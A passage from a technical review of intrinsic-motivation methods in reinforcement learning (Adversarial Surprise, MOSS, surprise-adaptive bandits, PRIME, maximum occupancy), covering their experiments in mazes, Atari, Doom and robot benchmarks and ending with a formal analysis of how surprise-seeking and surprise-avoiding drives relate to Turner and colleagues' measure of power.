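Fickinger and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of the game, the agent explores widely enough that every state lies within T steps of one it visits, where T is the length of Control's turn. They call a state a dark room if no other state has less observation noise. The proof assumes that each observation belongs to only one state, that Control can reach some dark room from every state with certainty in exactly T steps, and that the agent can get back from there within T steps.

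The proof uses the entropy identity. Control always does best by ending its turn in a dark room, so the noise term is the same whatever Explore does. Explore can then raise Control's observation entropy only by raising the state entropy, which means making Control end its turns in many different dark rooms. If some region were more than T steps from every dark room that the agent visits, Explore could gain by ending its turn there, because Control would have to go to a new dark room.

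The assumption about dark rooms is very strong. If one noisy room takes longer than T steps to leave, Explore can end its turn there every time, and the television can attract the agent again. Requiring certainty also excludes most environments in which movement is partly random. Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee may be weak, because an agent that can cross the whole house in T steps satisfies the theorem by visiting a single dark room.

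The theorem also assumes that Explore can choose the handover state freely. In the actual game, Explore has to reach that state from wherever Control left the agent, and Control can take advantage of this.

### Mazes, Atari games and Doom

The first experiments used mazes with four rooms, some empty and others with lights that changed colour at random. The agent saw only a small area around itself and received no task reward. Over training, Adversarial Surprise visited all four rooms, and it visited more rooms per episode than any method it was compared with. RND stayed with the flashing lights, while SMiRL remained in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Asymmetric Self-Play, in which one policy earns reward for reaching situations that a second can't reproduce, also did poorly. The first policy could win by stopping in front of random lights, because the second had almost no chance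 of matching their exact pattern.

Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games without showing them the score, then compared their scores. Adversarial Surprise did best in Berzerk, Assault and Space Invaders. SMiRL did best in Freeway, where the player has to avoid cars. In Doom's Take Cover map, where enemies shoot at the player, Adversarial Surprise again scored highest. During the first 1,000 training steps it also visited every position along the map, whereas RND missed both edges and SMiRL missed one. Coverage that early in training is weak evidence of what the agents learned.

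The Atari scores are less reliable than they look. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers ran six random seeds for each method but compared only the best three, as a measure of best-case performance, though the caption for the Atari results gives five seeds. Selecting runs this way can make a method that fails half the time look as good as one that always works. This matters especially for Adversarial Surprise, because Hugessen and colleagues criticize its adversarial training as prone to instability.

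### Locking the door

In another maze, the agent could flip a switch to stop the lights from changing. RND and Asymmetric Self-Play didn't learn to use it, while SMiRL and Adversarial Surprise used it about equally often. When the researchers restarted the density model after every round instead of every episode, Adversarial Surprise flipped the switch more often than SMiRL. They suggest that with no earlier states to return to, the agent had more reason to reduce entropy immediately.

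The most striking behaviour appeared in a maze with one dark room and one noisy room. The door between them was in a different place in each episode, and a key allowed the agent to lock it. The agent started in the noisy room with the door open. Control had the first 32 steps, Explore the next 32 and Control the last 32. Training went through these phases:

1. At first, the agent moved about at random.
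2. Control learned to find the door and go into the dark room.
3. Explore learned to return to the noisy room and go as far from the door as possible, so that Control couldn't get back before its surprise began to count.
4. Control learned to enter the dark room and lock the door during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get out.

A SMiRL agent could learn the second step by itself. But it would gain little by locking the door, because nothing would take it back to the lights once it was in the dark room. Locking the door helps Control because Explore takes over next and would otherwise undo its work. The lock protects Control's reward in a turn that begins 32 steps later, though it doesn't lower surprise in the dark room during the first turn.

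The game can also work against exploration. A locked door limits the states in which Explore can hand over to Control, but the coverage theorem assumes no such limit. If Control became good enough at shutting the agent in, the agent could explore less than one with only the Explore policy.

### Two sets of skills in one network

Zhao and colleagues' MOSS controls the agent with a single network instead of competing policies. They want it to work whether or not the environment provides surprises of its own. Their example is a robot butler that does routine chores most days but may one day have to put out a fire. MOSS builds on CIC, the skill-learning method whose best version rewards only the entropy of behaviour. The network's input is the state and a skill, which is a list of 64 numbers.

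In the first half of each episode, every number in the skill lies between 0 and 1. For each change of state, the agent earns

r = log(1 + average distance to the nearest neighbours),

where the neighbours are the most similar changes of state in a random sample of its past experience. In the second half, the numbers lie between −1 and 0 and the agent earns −r. It draws a new skill every 50 steps. The network can always tell from the skill which sign applies, so it can learn opposite behaviours for the same state. With only the first kind of skill, MOSS would be identical to CIC.

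Both halves compare the agent's movements with experience from many episodes, whereas SMiRL measures surprise against the current episode. A minimizing skill therefore favours movements that are common in the agent's experience, and has no particular reason to return to places the agent visited earlier in the same episode.

### Twelve tasks and two Doom maps

Zhao and colleagues mainly tested MOSS on the 12-task benchmark that Laskin and colleagues had used for CIC, with the same amounts of practice. The benchmark has four tasks for each of three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a quadruped and an arm. Zhao and colleagues ran each task with 12 seeds, divided each score by an expert's, and averaged the middle half of the runs to reduce the influence of outliers. By this measure, MOSS scored 6% higher than CIC, the next best method. Its optimality gap, the average amount by which runs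 fell short of the expert, was 20% smaller.

Averaging the unadjusted scores over the four tasks for each robot shows where the gain came from:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | 791 | 676 | 150 |
| CIC | 783 | 524 | 145 |
| RND | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Adversarial Surprise (better of its two policies) | 579 | 420 | 141 |

Almost all of MOSS's advantage over CIC is on the quadruped, where RND, which only seeks novelty, does nearly as well. So the benchmark supports MOSS as the best all-round method tested, but it is weaker evidence that the quadruped needed to avoid surprise.

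Further tests on the walker bear more directly on the two drives:

- **Noise.** The researchers added random noise to the robot's actions on 30% of steps. CIC's performance dropped, while that of MOSS hardly changed. This noise disturbs the robot's own movements, so the test doesn't show how MOSS would behave in front of a noisy television.
- **One shared skill set.** When both signs used skills between 0 and 1, performance was poor. The policy could no longer tell which sign applied, so the expected reward for any movement was zero, as when one adds the two rewards with equal weights.
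- **Avoiding surprise only.** CIC with its sign reversed also did poorly. Zhao and colleagues explain that most of the tasks require exploration in a world where little happens by itself.
- **Other proportions.** Seeking surprise for 60% of each episode raised the score for running from 531 to 599. CIC, which seeks surprise all the time, scored 535. Some time spent avoiding surprise therefore seems useful, though less than half.

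The contribution of the minimizing skills is less clear. Without any training on the task, the quadruped scored 110 for standing with minimizing skills and 767 with maximizing ones, so the minimizing skills are poor behaviours in themselves. They may still help by giving the network practice at slowing down and recovering from the positions reached in the first half of the episode, but the experiments don't isolate that effect. Other design choices also matter. Shortening the skill from 64 numbers to 16 raised the walker's score for flips from 729 to 934 and lowered its score for running from 531 to 245. Both changes are much larger than the gains over CIC on that robot.

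Doom provides the disturbances that the robot tasks lack. MOSS outscored the sign-reversed CIC on both maps, by 510 to 462 on Defend the Line and by 63,497 to 51,793 on Take Cover. Zhao and colleagues left out the top and bottom 10% of scores because the games are so random. These results suggest that a surprise minimizer benefits from also seeking surprise, even in an environment full of disturbances. The results don't include scores for an agent that only seeks surprise, so they can't show whether minimizing surprise helped.

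### Why Adversarial Surprise did worse on the benchmark

Adversarial Surprise did much worse than MOSS with the walker and the quadruped, even though Zhao and colleagues trained each of its two policies for 2 million steps, 4 million in total. But each policy has its own network and learns only from its own steps, whereas MOSS trains one network on all its experience.

The environment probably matters more. The benchmark's robots move deterministically, and nothing changes unless they act, so Control can lower its surprise by coming to rest, whatever state Explore leaves the robot in. If Control can do this reliably within half a turn, Explore gets about the same reward whatever it does and has little to learn from. The scores before task training fit this explanation. Both policies scored 28 for walking with the two-legged robot, compared with 112 for MOSS and 174 for CIC, so they had apparently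 learned very little about moving. With the arm, where balance isn't a problem, Adversarial Surprise came close to the other two methods, and one of its policies had the highest score of any method on one task.

MOSS also takes much from CIC, which does much better than Adversarial Surprise on the walker and the quadruped. CIC measures entropy with learned features, while Adversarial Surprise fits simple distributions to raw observations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that alternating between skills is better than making policies compete. Zhao and colleagues tested MOSS only on the robots and in Doom, and compared it with Adversarial Surprise only on the robots. A fairer test would give both methods the same features and run them on the robots and in mazes with noisy rooms.

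### What later work has done

Later work on the robot benchmark has mostly not used either of the combined methods. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) reports the best results on the same 12 tasks, though its ten baselines include CIC but neither combined method. *SEMDICE* (2025) returns to maximizing state entropy alone.

*AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related conflict between exploring widely and keeping skills distinct. The changes that each aim would make to the network's parameters opposed each other in more than 99.9% of samples with the walker and the quadruped, and in 78% with the arm. AMPED removes from one change the part that works against the other, then adds the two. This wouldn't reconcile seeking and avoiding the same surprise, because the two changes would be exact opposites. Removing the conflicting part of one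 would leave nothing of it, so each update would serve only one drive. The drives need separate policies or skills, as in Adversarial Surprise and MOSS.

Hugessen and colleagues criticize Adversarial Surprise for unstable training, and both methods for switching drives after a fixed number of steps. A robot butler that switched this way would spend half of each episode seeking surprise, whether the house was quiet or on fire. Hugessen and colleagues instead propose an agent that learns from experience which drive to follow.

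## Can an agent find out which drive suits its environment?

To choose between seeking and avoiding surprise, an agent needs a way to measure how well each drive is working without relying on a task score. Berseth and colleagues had already devised such a measure for sorting environments, based on their comparison of SMiRL, the novelty-seeking method RND and random play.

### How far entropy can move

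Their measure, the relative entropy gap, is

gap = (SMiRL's entropy − random entropy) + (RND's entropy − random entropy).

The first bracket is normally negative and the second positive. In an unstable environment, random play already produces nearly as much variety as novelty seeking does, while a skilled minimizer can bring entropy far down, so the gap is negative. In a stable environment, an agent that acts at random stays close to where it started. There is then little entropy to remove and a lot to add, which makes the gap positive. The averages over three runs were:

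| Environment | SMiRL minus random | RND minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | −56.9 | 11.3 | −45.6 |
| Doom, Defend the Line | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −7.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | −10.2 | 1.9 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | −23.1 | 20.4 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | 5.8 | −5.5 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

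(The raw entropies in the paper's appendix imply −6.1 for Take Cover and 1.1 for River Raid, but the signs stay the same.)

The sign of the gap is more informative than its size. Each entropy is a sum over many pixels or board cells, so we can't conclude from the figures that Defend the Line is four times as unstable as Tetris. A gap near zero is also ambiguous. In Gravitar, both agents changed the entropy a great deal, by similar amounts in opposite directions. In River Raid, SMiRL had more entropy than random play and RND had less, so neither moved entropy in the expected direction. The gap therefore depends on both the game and how well the two agents trained.

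The gap can be negative even in a place where nothing happens on its own. Suppose an agent wandering at random through the quiet eight-room house reaches an entropy of 2.5 bits. An entropy maximizer reaches 3 bits, which is 0.5 more than the random agent, and a surprise minimizer reaches 0, which is 2.5 less. The gap is therefore 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. By this measure the house is unstable, although the agent itself causes all the change.

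Nor does a large negative gap guarantee a good score: in Assault, where SMiRL hid, Fickinger and colleagues found that it scored poorly.

### A bandit that chooses the sign

The surprise-adaptive agent that Hugessen and colleagues built makes a similar comparison while it trains. They treat the choice of drive as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. The two arms are the rewards log p(s) and −log p(s). The agent picks one at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.

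Before training, the agent plays some episodes at random and records their average entropy, H_random. After each training episode, the bandit receives the feedback

f = |(H_episode − H_random) / H_random|,

where H_episode is the entropy of the density model when the episode ends. A large departure from the random level counts as control because a random agent doesn't respond to what it observes.

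In the quiet house, where an agent acting at random reaches an entropy of 2.5 bits, minimizing gives a feedback of 2.5/2.5 = 1 and maximizing gives 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The bandit therefore favours minimizing, and the agent ends up sitting in the kitchen. If the doors are stiff, an agent acting at random rarely leaves the first room and reaches only 0.8 bits. Minimizing still gives 1, but maximizing gives 2.2/0.8 = 2.75, so the agent explores.

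In general, maximizing entropy gets more reward than minimizing it when the entropy of random play is below the midpoint (1.5 bits in this house) between the lowest and highest entropy the agent can reach. This is also the condition for a positive entropy gap, so the bandit can learn the gap's sign without training two separate agents. It doesn't solve the dark-room problem, because it detects whether random play is nearer the top or the bottom of that range, not whether the world is disturbing the agent.

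The bandit also has to keep checking the less promising arm. It uses a standard rule called upper confidence bounds, which gives each arm the score

average feedback + √(ln t / N),

where t is the number of episodes so far and N is how often the agent has chosen that arm. Suppose that after 100 episodes in the quiet house, the agent has minimized 96 times and maximized 4 times. Minimizing scores 1 + 0.22 = 1.22 and maximizing scores 0.2 + 1.07 = 1.27, so the agent tries maximizing once more. That lowers its bonus to 0.96, and the agent goes back to minimizing. Hugessen and colleagues multiplied the bonus by √2 or 2, depending on the environment, which makes the agent check more often.

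This rule works best when each arm's average feedback is fixed. Here the feedback grows as the policy gets better at following that drive, so the agent could start favoring the other drive before it has learned the slower one. For example, a minimizer that first has to find a hidden safe room would receive little feedback in its early episodes.

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching the sign changes what the agent is trying to learn even if the environment stays the same. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the policy receives the chosen sign and the density model's parameters as inputs, so the reward remains a fixed function of what the policy observes. Switching changes only how much practice the policy gets with each sign.

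A more practical limitation is that the agent must keep the drive it chooses for a whole episode. If a fire starts halfway through a robot butler's day, the butler can't change drives until the next day. Hugessen and colleagues suggest letting the agent adapt at any time as a next step. Fickinger and colleagues had proposed something similar for their own method, with a third policy that decides when to explore and when to control.

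### Mazes, butterflies and simplified Atari games

Hugessen and colleagues compared the adaptive agent with one that only minimizes surprise, one that only maximizes it, one trained on the task reward, and one that acts at random. They trained the learning agents for 10 million steps and averaged the results over five seeds.

In a static maze, the minimizer stood still, while the maximizer and the adaptive agent both learned to reach the goal consistently. The adaptive agent's bandit settled on maximizing in the maze and minimizing in Tetris, where the adaptive agent and the pure minimizer both survived to the 200-step limit. Both learned Tetris faster than the agent trained on the game's own reward, which supports Berseth and colleagues' suggestion that surprise can be a better training signal than a rare penalty for losing.

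The third environment, Butterflies, is a field where butterflies move at random and disappear when the agent catches them. Each catch removes a source of change, so the minimizer learned to catch them and the maximizer learned to avoid them. On a 32-by-32 grid, the bandit chose minimizing, and the adaptive agent caught more than half of the butterflies without any reward for doing so.

On a map of 10 by 10 cells, the bandit chose maximizing and the agent avoided the butterflies. The map is so small that an agent acting at random bumps into most of them, which leaves little entropy for a minimizer to remove. Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies on the large map:

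- With very few butterflies, random play caught hardly any. The bandit chose minimizing, and the agent caught almost all of them.
- At low and medium densities, the two drives changed entropy by about the same amount, and the bandit kept switching between them.
- At high and very high densities, random play caught many butterflies. The bandit chose maximizing, and the agent scored badly because it avoided them.

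In every case, the bandit did what its feedback rewards, which is to depart from random play, whether by preserving disorder or removing it. At high density, letting the butterflies live was the larger departure. Adding butterflies can therefore lead the agent to do the opposite of what the designer wants, even when the rules stay the same.

The researchers also tested MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games that they hadn't chosen for their entropy. The bandit again picked the drive that changed entropy more, even where the difference was small. The resulting scores were close to the task-trained agent's in Freeway and Breakout, but not in Seaquest, Space Invaders or Asterix. In those three games, the task-trained agent had about the same entropy as random play. Good play therefore produces almost no feedback from the bandit, and an agent that gets better at controlling entropy may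 be moving away from good play.

### Two results for Freeway

The last test used the original Atari version of Freeway, with images as observations. The task-trained agent scored highest, followed by the adaptive agent and then, slightly behind, the maximizer. The pure minimizer scored zero. But Fickinger and colleagues had found that SMiRL, which uses the same kind of reward as the minimizer, outperformed their other methods in Freeway. They said this was because low entropy in this game means staying alive and not being hit by cars.

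The rules of *Freeway* don't fit that explanation. The player moves a chicken up or down, or leaves it where it is, and gets a point each time it crosses all the lanes of traffic, according to Gymnasium's *Freeway*, the documentation for a widely used version of the game. The original *Freeway manual* adds that a car only knocks the chicken back, by one lane or to the start, and that the chicken always gets up. The player therefore doesn't need to keep the chicken alive. A chicken that stays at the bottom of the screen avoids every car but never scores.

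That is also the obvious way to keep the screen familiar. On their project page, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe an agent in Freeway that lowers entropy "by not moving". The zero is thus what the objective predicts, and SMiRL's high score in the earlier experiment is the result that needs explaining. Both teams modelled each pixel with its own Gaussian, but their experiments differed in other ways:

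| | Fickinger and colleagues | Hugessen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | PPO, which adjusts the probability of each action | DQN, which estimates each action's future reward |
| Images in the density model | Four recent frames, each shrunk to 20 by 20 pixels | Standard DQN images |
| Density model restarts | After each lost life | After each episode |
| Results compared | Best three of six runs | Average of five runs |

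The restarts probably made no difference, since the chicken has no lives to lose. The choice of runs is a more likely cause. Most of what changes on the screen is traffic, which the chicken can't control, so the agent's actions have little effect on its reward. Some runs might have ended up pressing "up" most of the time for reasons unrelated to surprise, and that is enough to score. Picking the best three runs would then favour those in which the agent failed to minimize surprise.

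The algorithms could add to this effect. PPO usually chooses actions at random according to their probabilities, so even a slight preference for "up" can take the chicken across. By the end of training, the DQN agents chose the action they estimated to be best about 99% of the time. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations. Plotting score against entropy for all six earlier runs would be a direct check. If the high-scoring runs had more entropy than a motionless chicken, SMiRL got the higher score because it failed to minimize entropy.

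Fickinger and colleagues found that novelty seeking with RND hurt performance in Freeway, whereas Hugessen and colleagues' entropy maximizer scored well. These results are compatible because RND measures novelty against all of training, so its reward for crossing the road shrinks as the view becomes familiar. The maximizer's density model restarts each episode, so moving up and down the screen remains a reliable way to raise entropy.

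### One reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar avoid choosing a sign altogether by giving their agent, PRIME, a single reward. For an action a in state s, the ideal version is

U(s, a) = I(θ; S′) − λH(S′ | θ),

where S′ is the next state and θ stands for the unknown rules of the environment. I(θ; S′) is the information gain about those rules. H(S′ | θ) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew them, averaged over the rules it considers possible. The weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments.

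Information gain is itself a difference between two kinds of surprise:

I(θ; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | θ).

H(S′) is the agent's expected surprise, and subtracting H(S′ | θ) leaves the part that learning could remove. Substituting this difference into the reward gives U = H(S′) − (1 + λ)H(S′ | θ).

Suppose that an agent can press three buttons, each connected to a lamp that turns red or blue. It has never tried the first, but knows that it always produces the same colour, with either equally likely. It has learned that the second produces a random colour and the third always produces red. In bits, the values are:

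| Button | Expected surprise | Part that can't be learned away | Information gain | U with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent presses the untried button first. One press reveals its colour, and the button's value then falls to 0. From then on, the agent prefers either of the two predictable buttons to the random one. It has gone from seeking surprise to avoiding it, although its reward formula has not changed.

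An agent rewarded only for surprise would at first value the untried button and the random button equally, and would later prefer the random one. Viteri and colleagues analyse such a case in a small environment with an alarm and a random display. Their surprise-seeking agent is rewarded for keeping the display active, though it already knows how random the display is and learns nothing about the world. Making the agent more patient doesn't change its preference.

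PRIME's reward comes from expected free energy, but the resulting surprise minimization is closer to minimizing the entropy rate than to SMiRL. Once PRIME has learned to predict the quiet house, it has no reason to prefer sitting in the kitchen to patrolling the rooms in a fixed circle.

### How PRIME estimates the two parts

Calculating U exactly would require a probability distribution over all possible rules. PRIME uses substitutes that don't involve predicting the next state. For information gain, it counts how often it has taken an action in a given situation. With N earlier tries, the value is

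0.405 × tanh²(1/√(N + 1)),

which is 0.235 for the first try and 0.004 after 99. The count stands in for information gain because earlier work had derived an upper limit on information gain that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It is a rough substitute, since a rule that the agent could learn in one try and a rule that takes a hundred tries receive the same bonus.

Furutanpey and Dustdar also estimated novelty from the disagreement among five networks that predict future reward. The networks learned from the same targets, and their disagreement shrank to around 10⁻⁷, so in practice the count supplied the whole novelty reward.

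PRIME estimates randomness by measuring how much outcomes vary when the agent takes the same action in similar situations. It calculates this variation for the predicted rewards, the learned image features and the raw image, and uses the largest of the three. It then subtracts half the novelty predicted over the next four steps and penalizes only the remainder. The agent can therefore cross a noisy area without penalty if there is enough to learn on the other side.

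The change from exploring to avoiding randomness follows directly from the formula, because the count bonus approaches 0 and only the penalty remains. The formal result depends on stronger assumptions, namely that the agent keeps visiting the relevant situations and that the networks can represent the correct predictions and converge to them. Furutanpey and Dustdar say they haven't established this convergence.

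### PRIME on two small grids

They tested PRIME on 10-by-10 versions of Butterflies and Maze, with the same settings for both and 15 seeds. The agents trained for 250,000 and 200,000 steps respectively, far fewer than in the experiments with the adaptive agent. "Peak" in the table is the best average over 20 consecutive episodes:

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak catches | Peak share of episodes reaching the maze exit |
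|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | not reported | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 1% |
| Disagreement (curiosity) | 1.72 | 2.99 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 79% |
| Task reward | 4.11 | 5.66 | 93% |

PRIME did well in both environments, while SMiRL failed in the maze and the disagreement method caught fewer butterflies than random play. But RND, which rewards only novelty, also did well in both. It reached the exit more reliably than PRIME, though it caught slightly fewer butterflies. These two grids therefore don't show that an agent needs both drives.

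By the end of training, the share of episodes in which PRIME reached the maze exit had fallen to 4%, and the other agents without a task reward declined as well. The agent trained on the task kept reaching the exit in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar consider the decline expected because an agent that has learned the maze has no further reason to go to the exit. They propose saving the policy at its peak, then training it on a task. But they identified the peak from the task score, which an agent without a task wouldn't have.

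The butterfly result also has a different cause from the one the theory suggests. PRIME's count depends on the agent's position, its action and how many butterflies are left, but not on where the butterflies are. The researchers left out the butterflies' positions because their random movement teaches the agent nothing about the rules. Every catch changes the number of butterflies left, so positions the agent has already visited are treated as new again. Furutanpey and Dustdar therefore describe PRIME in this environment as a novelty seeker. It caught butterflies to reach rarely visited situations, whereas SMiRL catches them to make the field more predictable.

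PRIME caught butterflies on a small map, where the adaptive agent of Hugessen and colleagues avoided them, perhaps because the designers had in effect chosen which changes PRIME should count. Without that help, a count can mislead an agent. Viteri and colleagues describe a count-based reward under which every optimal policy skips an inspection that would have given the agent information about the world.

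The penalty for randomness hardly affected the result. Late in training on Butterflies, the novelty reward averaged about 0.006, while the measured randomness implied a typical penalty of at most about 0.002. In 70% of the training batches, expected novelty cancelled the penalty entirely. The butterflies also disappear when the agent catches them, so they are not a lasting source of noise as a television would be.

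Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that they haven't tested whether PRIME avoids such noise, and they leave a comparison with the adaptive agent and MOSS to a later study. They also didn't run PRIME with λ set to 0, which would remove the penalty and leave a pure novelty seeker. Comparing the two versions in an environment with a television that never switches off would test whether the penalty makes the agent turn away from noise once it has nothing left to learn.

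## Which drive better captures power?

In the everyday sense, an agent has power if it could bring about whichever outcome it might want. Money gives people power because it helps them achieve many aims, while a person in handcuffs has little power because they could achieve few. Like empowerment, everyday power depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does.

### Average success over many goals

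Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give this idea a mathematical form. A goal is a reward R(s) for each state s. For a given goal, V*(s) is the highest total reward that any policy can expect to collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. Power is this best value, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)].

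The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose a goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a locked cell receives the cell's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places and stay in the better one averages 2/3, and with eight places the average is 8/9. In the house where seven rooms open onto a hall, the hall therefore has a power of 8/9.

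Distance has little effect on a patient agent's power. Turner and colleagues prove that the power of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if each can be reached from the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an agent that walks from the hall into the kitchen loses at most 0.01 in power. But if the door locks behind it, its power falls to 1/2.

An agent can have power without using it. Once an agent in the house has a goal, it goes to the best room for it and stays there. Its visitation entropy is 0, but it keeps nearly all its power as long as it can leave. If it locks itself in, it achieves its goal just as well but can no longer pursue a new one.

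The measure also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only possible goal is to be in the cell, the cell has the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing each goal with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. For example, suppose a corridor leads left to one room and right to two, with no way back, and each room has a different reward. Of the six ways to arrange the rewards, two put the best room on the left and four put it on the right. More generally, whenever a goal favours the side with fewer options, swapping rewards between matching rooms produces a goal that favours the other side. Of the rearrangements that favour one side, at least half therefore favour the side with more options.

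### A switch and a lock

A small example distinguishes power from both drives. A room has four corners, and its floor shakes so hard that the agent lands in a random corner at every step, whatever it does. If someone names a corner at random, the agent has a 1/4 chance of being there at the next step. If the agent flips a switch to stop the shaking, it can go straight to any corner and stay there, so its chance is 1. Each corner also has a lock that would hold the agent there permanently. A locked-in agent is in the right place only if its corner is named, so its chance is 1/4 again.

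| Situation | Chance of reaching a random target | Power with random rewards | Visitation entropy the agent can produce (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor shaking | 1/4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Floor still | 1 | 0.8 | anything from 0 to 2 |
| Locked in | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |

(The first row assumes that the agent can't reach the switch.)

A surprise minimizer has a strong reason to throw the switch. With the add-one predictor, 100 steps on the shaking floor produce about 205 bits of surprise, compared with about 17 bits for 100 steps in one corner. Once the agent is sitting still, the lock doesn't affect its reward, so it has no reason to avoid locking itself in. If its actions are partly random, locking itself in even increases its reward. An agent that goes to a random corner one time in ten and otherwise to its usual one has a visitation entropy of about 0.5 bits, which the lock would reduce to 0.

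An entropy maximizer gets 2 bits on the shaking floor without any effort. It could get at most 2 bits on a still floor, by patrolling the corners, so in the long run it has no reason to throw the switch. (In a run of 100 steps, patrolling spreads visits slightly more evenly than random shaking does, which adds about 2 bits in total.) It avoids the lock, which would reduce its entropy to zero.

Each drive therefore captures a different part of power. The surprise minimizer acquires power when it must overcome noise to reach a stable state, but once there it has no reason to keep that power. The entropy maximizer protects the options it has but doesn't distinguish between reaching every state by choice and by accident.

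Which part matters more depends on the time horizon. An agent on the shaking floor with the switch within reach could throw it and then pursue any goal, so with γ at 0.9 its power is already 0.77, compared with 0.8 once the floor is still. Throwing the switch adds only 0.03, whereas locking itself in afterwards would subtract 0.3. Over a long horizon, an entropy maximizer that never touches the switch has more power than a surprise minimizer that stops the floor and locks itself in. Over a single step, a minimizer that has thrown the switch but not yet used the lock has more power than the maximizer.

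Empowerment ranks the three situations correctly, at 0, 2 and 0 bits, but it can disagree with power in other cases. Suppose the agent has four buttons, each of which takes it to a different corner 75% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random. It can reach a randomly chosen target corner 75% of the time, and its empowerment is 0.79 bits. If it instead has two buttons that always work but lead to only two of the corners, it can reach a random target only half the time, yet its empowerment is 1 bit. Turner and colleagues' measure ranks the two cases in the same order as the success rates, with 0.70 for the four unreliable buttons and 0.67 for the two reliable ones. Empowerment penalizes unreliability more heavily because it measures how well an observer could infer the action from its result, rather than how often the agent reaches its target.

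### Variety against food and control

Supporters of the maximum occupancy principle have made the most direct comparisons between such drives. Their agent earns reward for varied actions and, if a weight β is above 0, also for unpredictable results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested it against an empowerment maximizer and a free-energy agent in an arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agents lost a unit of energy at every step and died when they ran out.

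With β at 0, the occupancy agent entered all four rooms. The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, moved back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, where it could reach many cells. The free-energy agent settled at the food. Given a cart with a hinged pole, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while the other two agents kept it nearly upright.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the free-energy agent never needs to vary its actions. Its objective averages the expected free energy of its possible actions, so it can always do at least as well by choosing the action with the lowest value every time. The designers gave it a target distribution q(s) that assigned almost the same probability to every state but slightly more to the food. In a predictable world, minimizing expected free energy is then equivalent to maximizing the reward log q(s), and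 the slightly higher probability of the food is enough to keep the agent there.

A SMiRL agent has no such fixed target and would start without any preference for the food over an empty corner, so the experiment doesn't show how SMiRL would have performed.

The choice of measure also favoured the occupancy agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues judged the agents by how widely and variably they moved, which is close to what that agent is rewarded for. Another of their experiments shows why this doesn't measure power. A simulated mouse could lure a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The occupancy agent circled in both directions about equally often, while an agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. The survival agent could also have gone the other way, so the two agents differed in how they used an ability that both had.

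The tests with noise are more relevant to the switch. In one room of the arena, the researchers made every action lead to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with β above 0 could be attracted to this room, though the attraction was weaker for far-sighted agents, which couldn't reliably get food there. In another test, a cart's commands sometimes failed on the right half of its track. Agents with a higher β spent more time on that half, which in some settings shortened their lives. With β at 1, the attraction was strongest when the commands failed at an intermediate rate, probably because a command that always fails is as predictable as one that always works.

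The closest case to the shaking floor is an agent with a pet that moved at random. The agent could open or close a fence that confined the pet. It left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and almost all the time when β was 1, because the pet's wandering then added to the agent's reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. An agent with the same preference would also leave the floor shaking.

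They also prove that path entropy is the only measure of occupancy with three properties: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a long path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. This is a good reason to measure occupancy with path entropy, but it doesn't show that occupancy measures power. Power need not add up along a path. For example, an agent that can reach any of a room's four corners doesn't become more powerful by visiting them all.

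### The contest with hidden food

In September 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extended the comparison to the small grid where food comes and goes unseen in two opposite corners. The occupancy agent travelled between the corners far more often than the free-energy agent, but the survival results were less one-sided.

The inverse temperature, d, determines how strictly the free-energy agent follows its best plan. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 increased the agent's average life from 539 to 4,883 steps and reduced the entropy of its positions from about 3.9 bits to 1. The occupancy agent lived about as long as the free-energy agent with d at 0.8, near the short-lived end of that range. At that setting, the free-energy agent spent 41% of its time on a food source, compared with 26% for the occupancy agent. No value of d gave the free-energy agent as much variety as the occupancy agent.

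The occupancy agent therefore does better on variety, and a strict free-energy agent does much better on survival. Survival should count heavily in a comparison of power, because a dead agent has no options. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say they compare the theories by the richness and spatial extent of the behaviour, and by whether goal-directed action appears without anyone specifying it.

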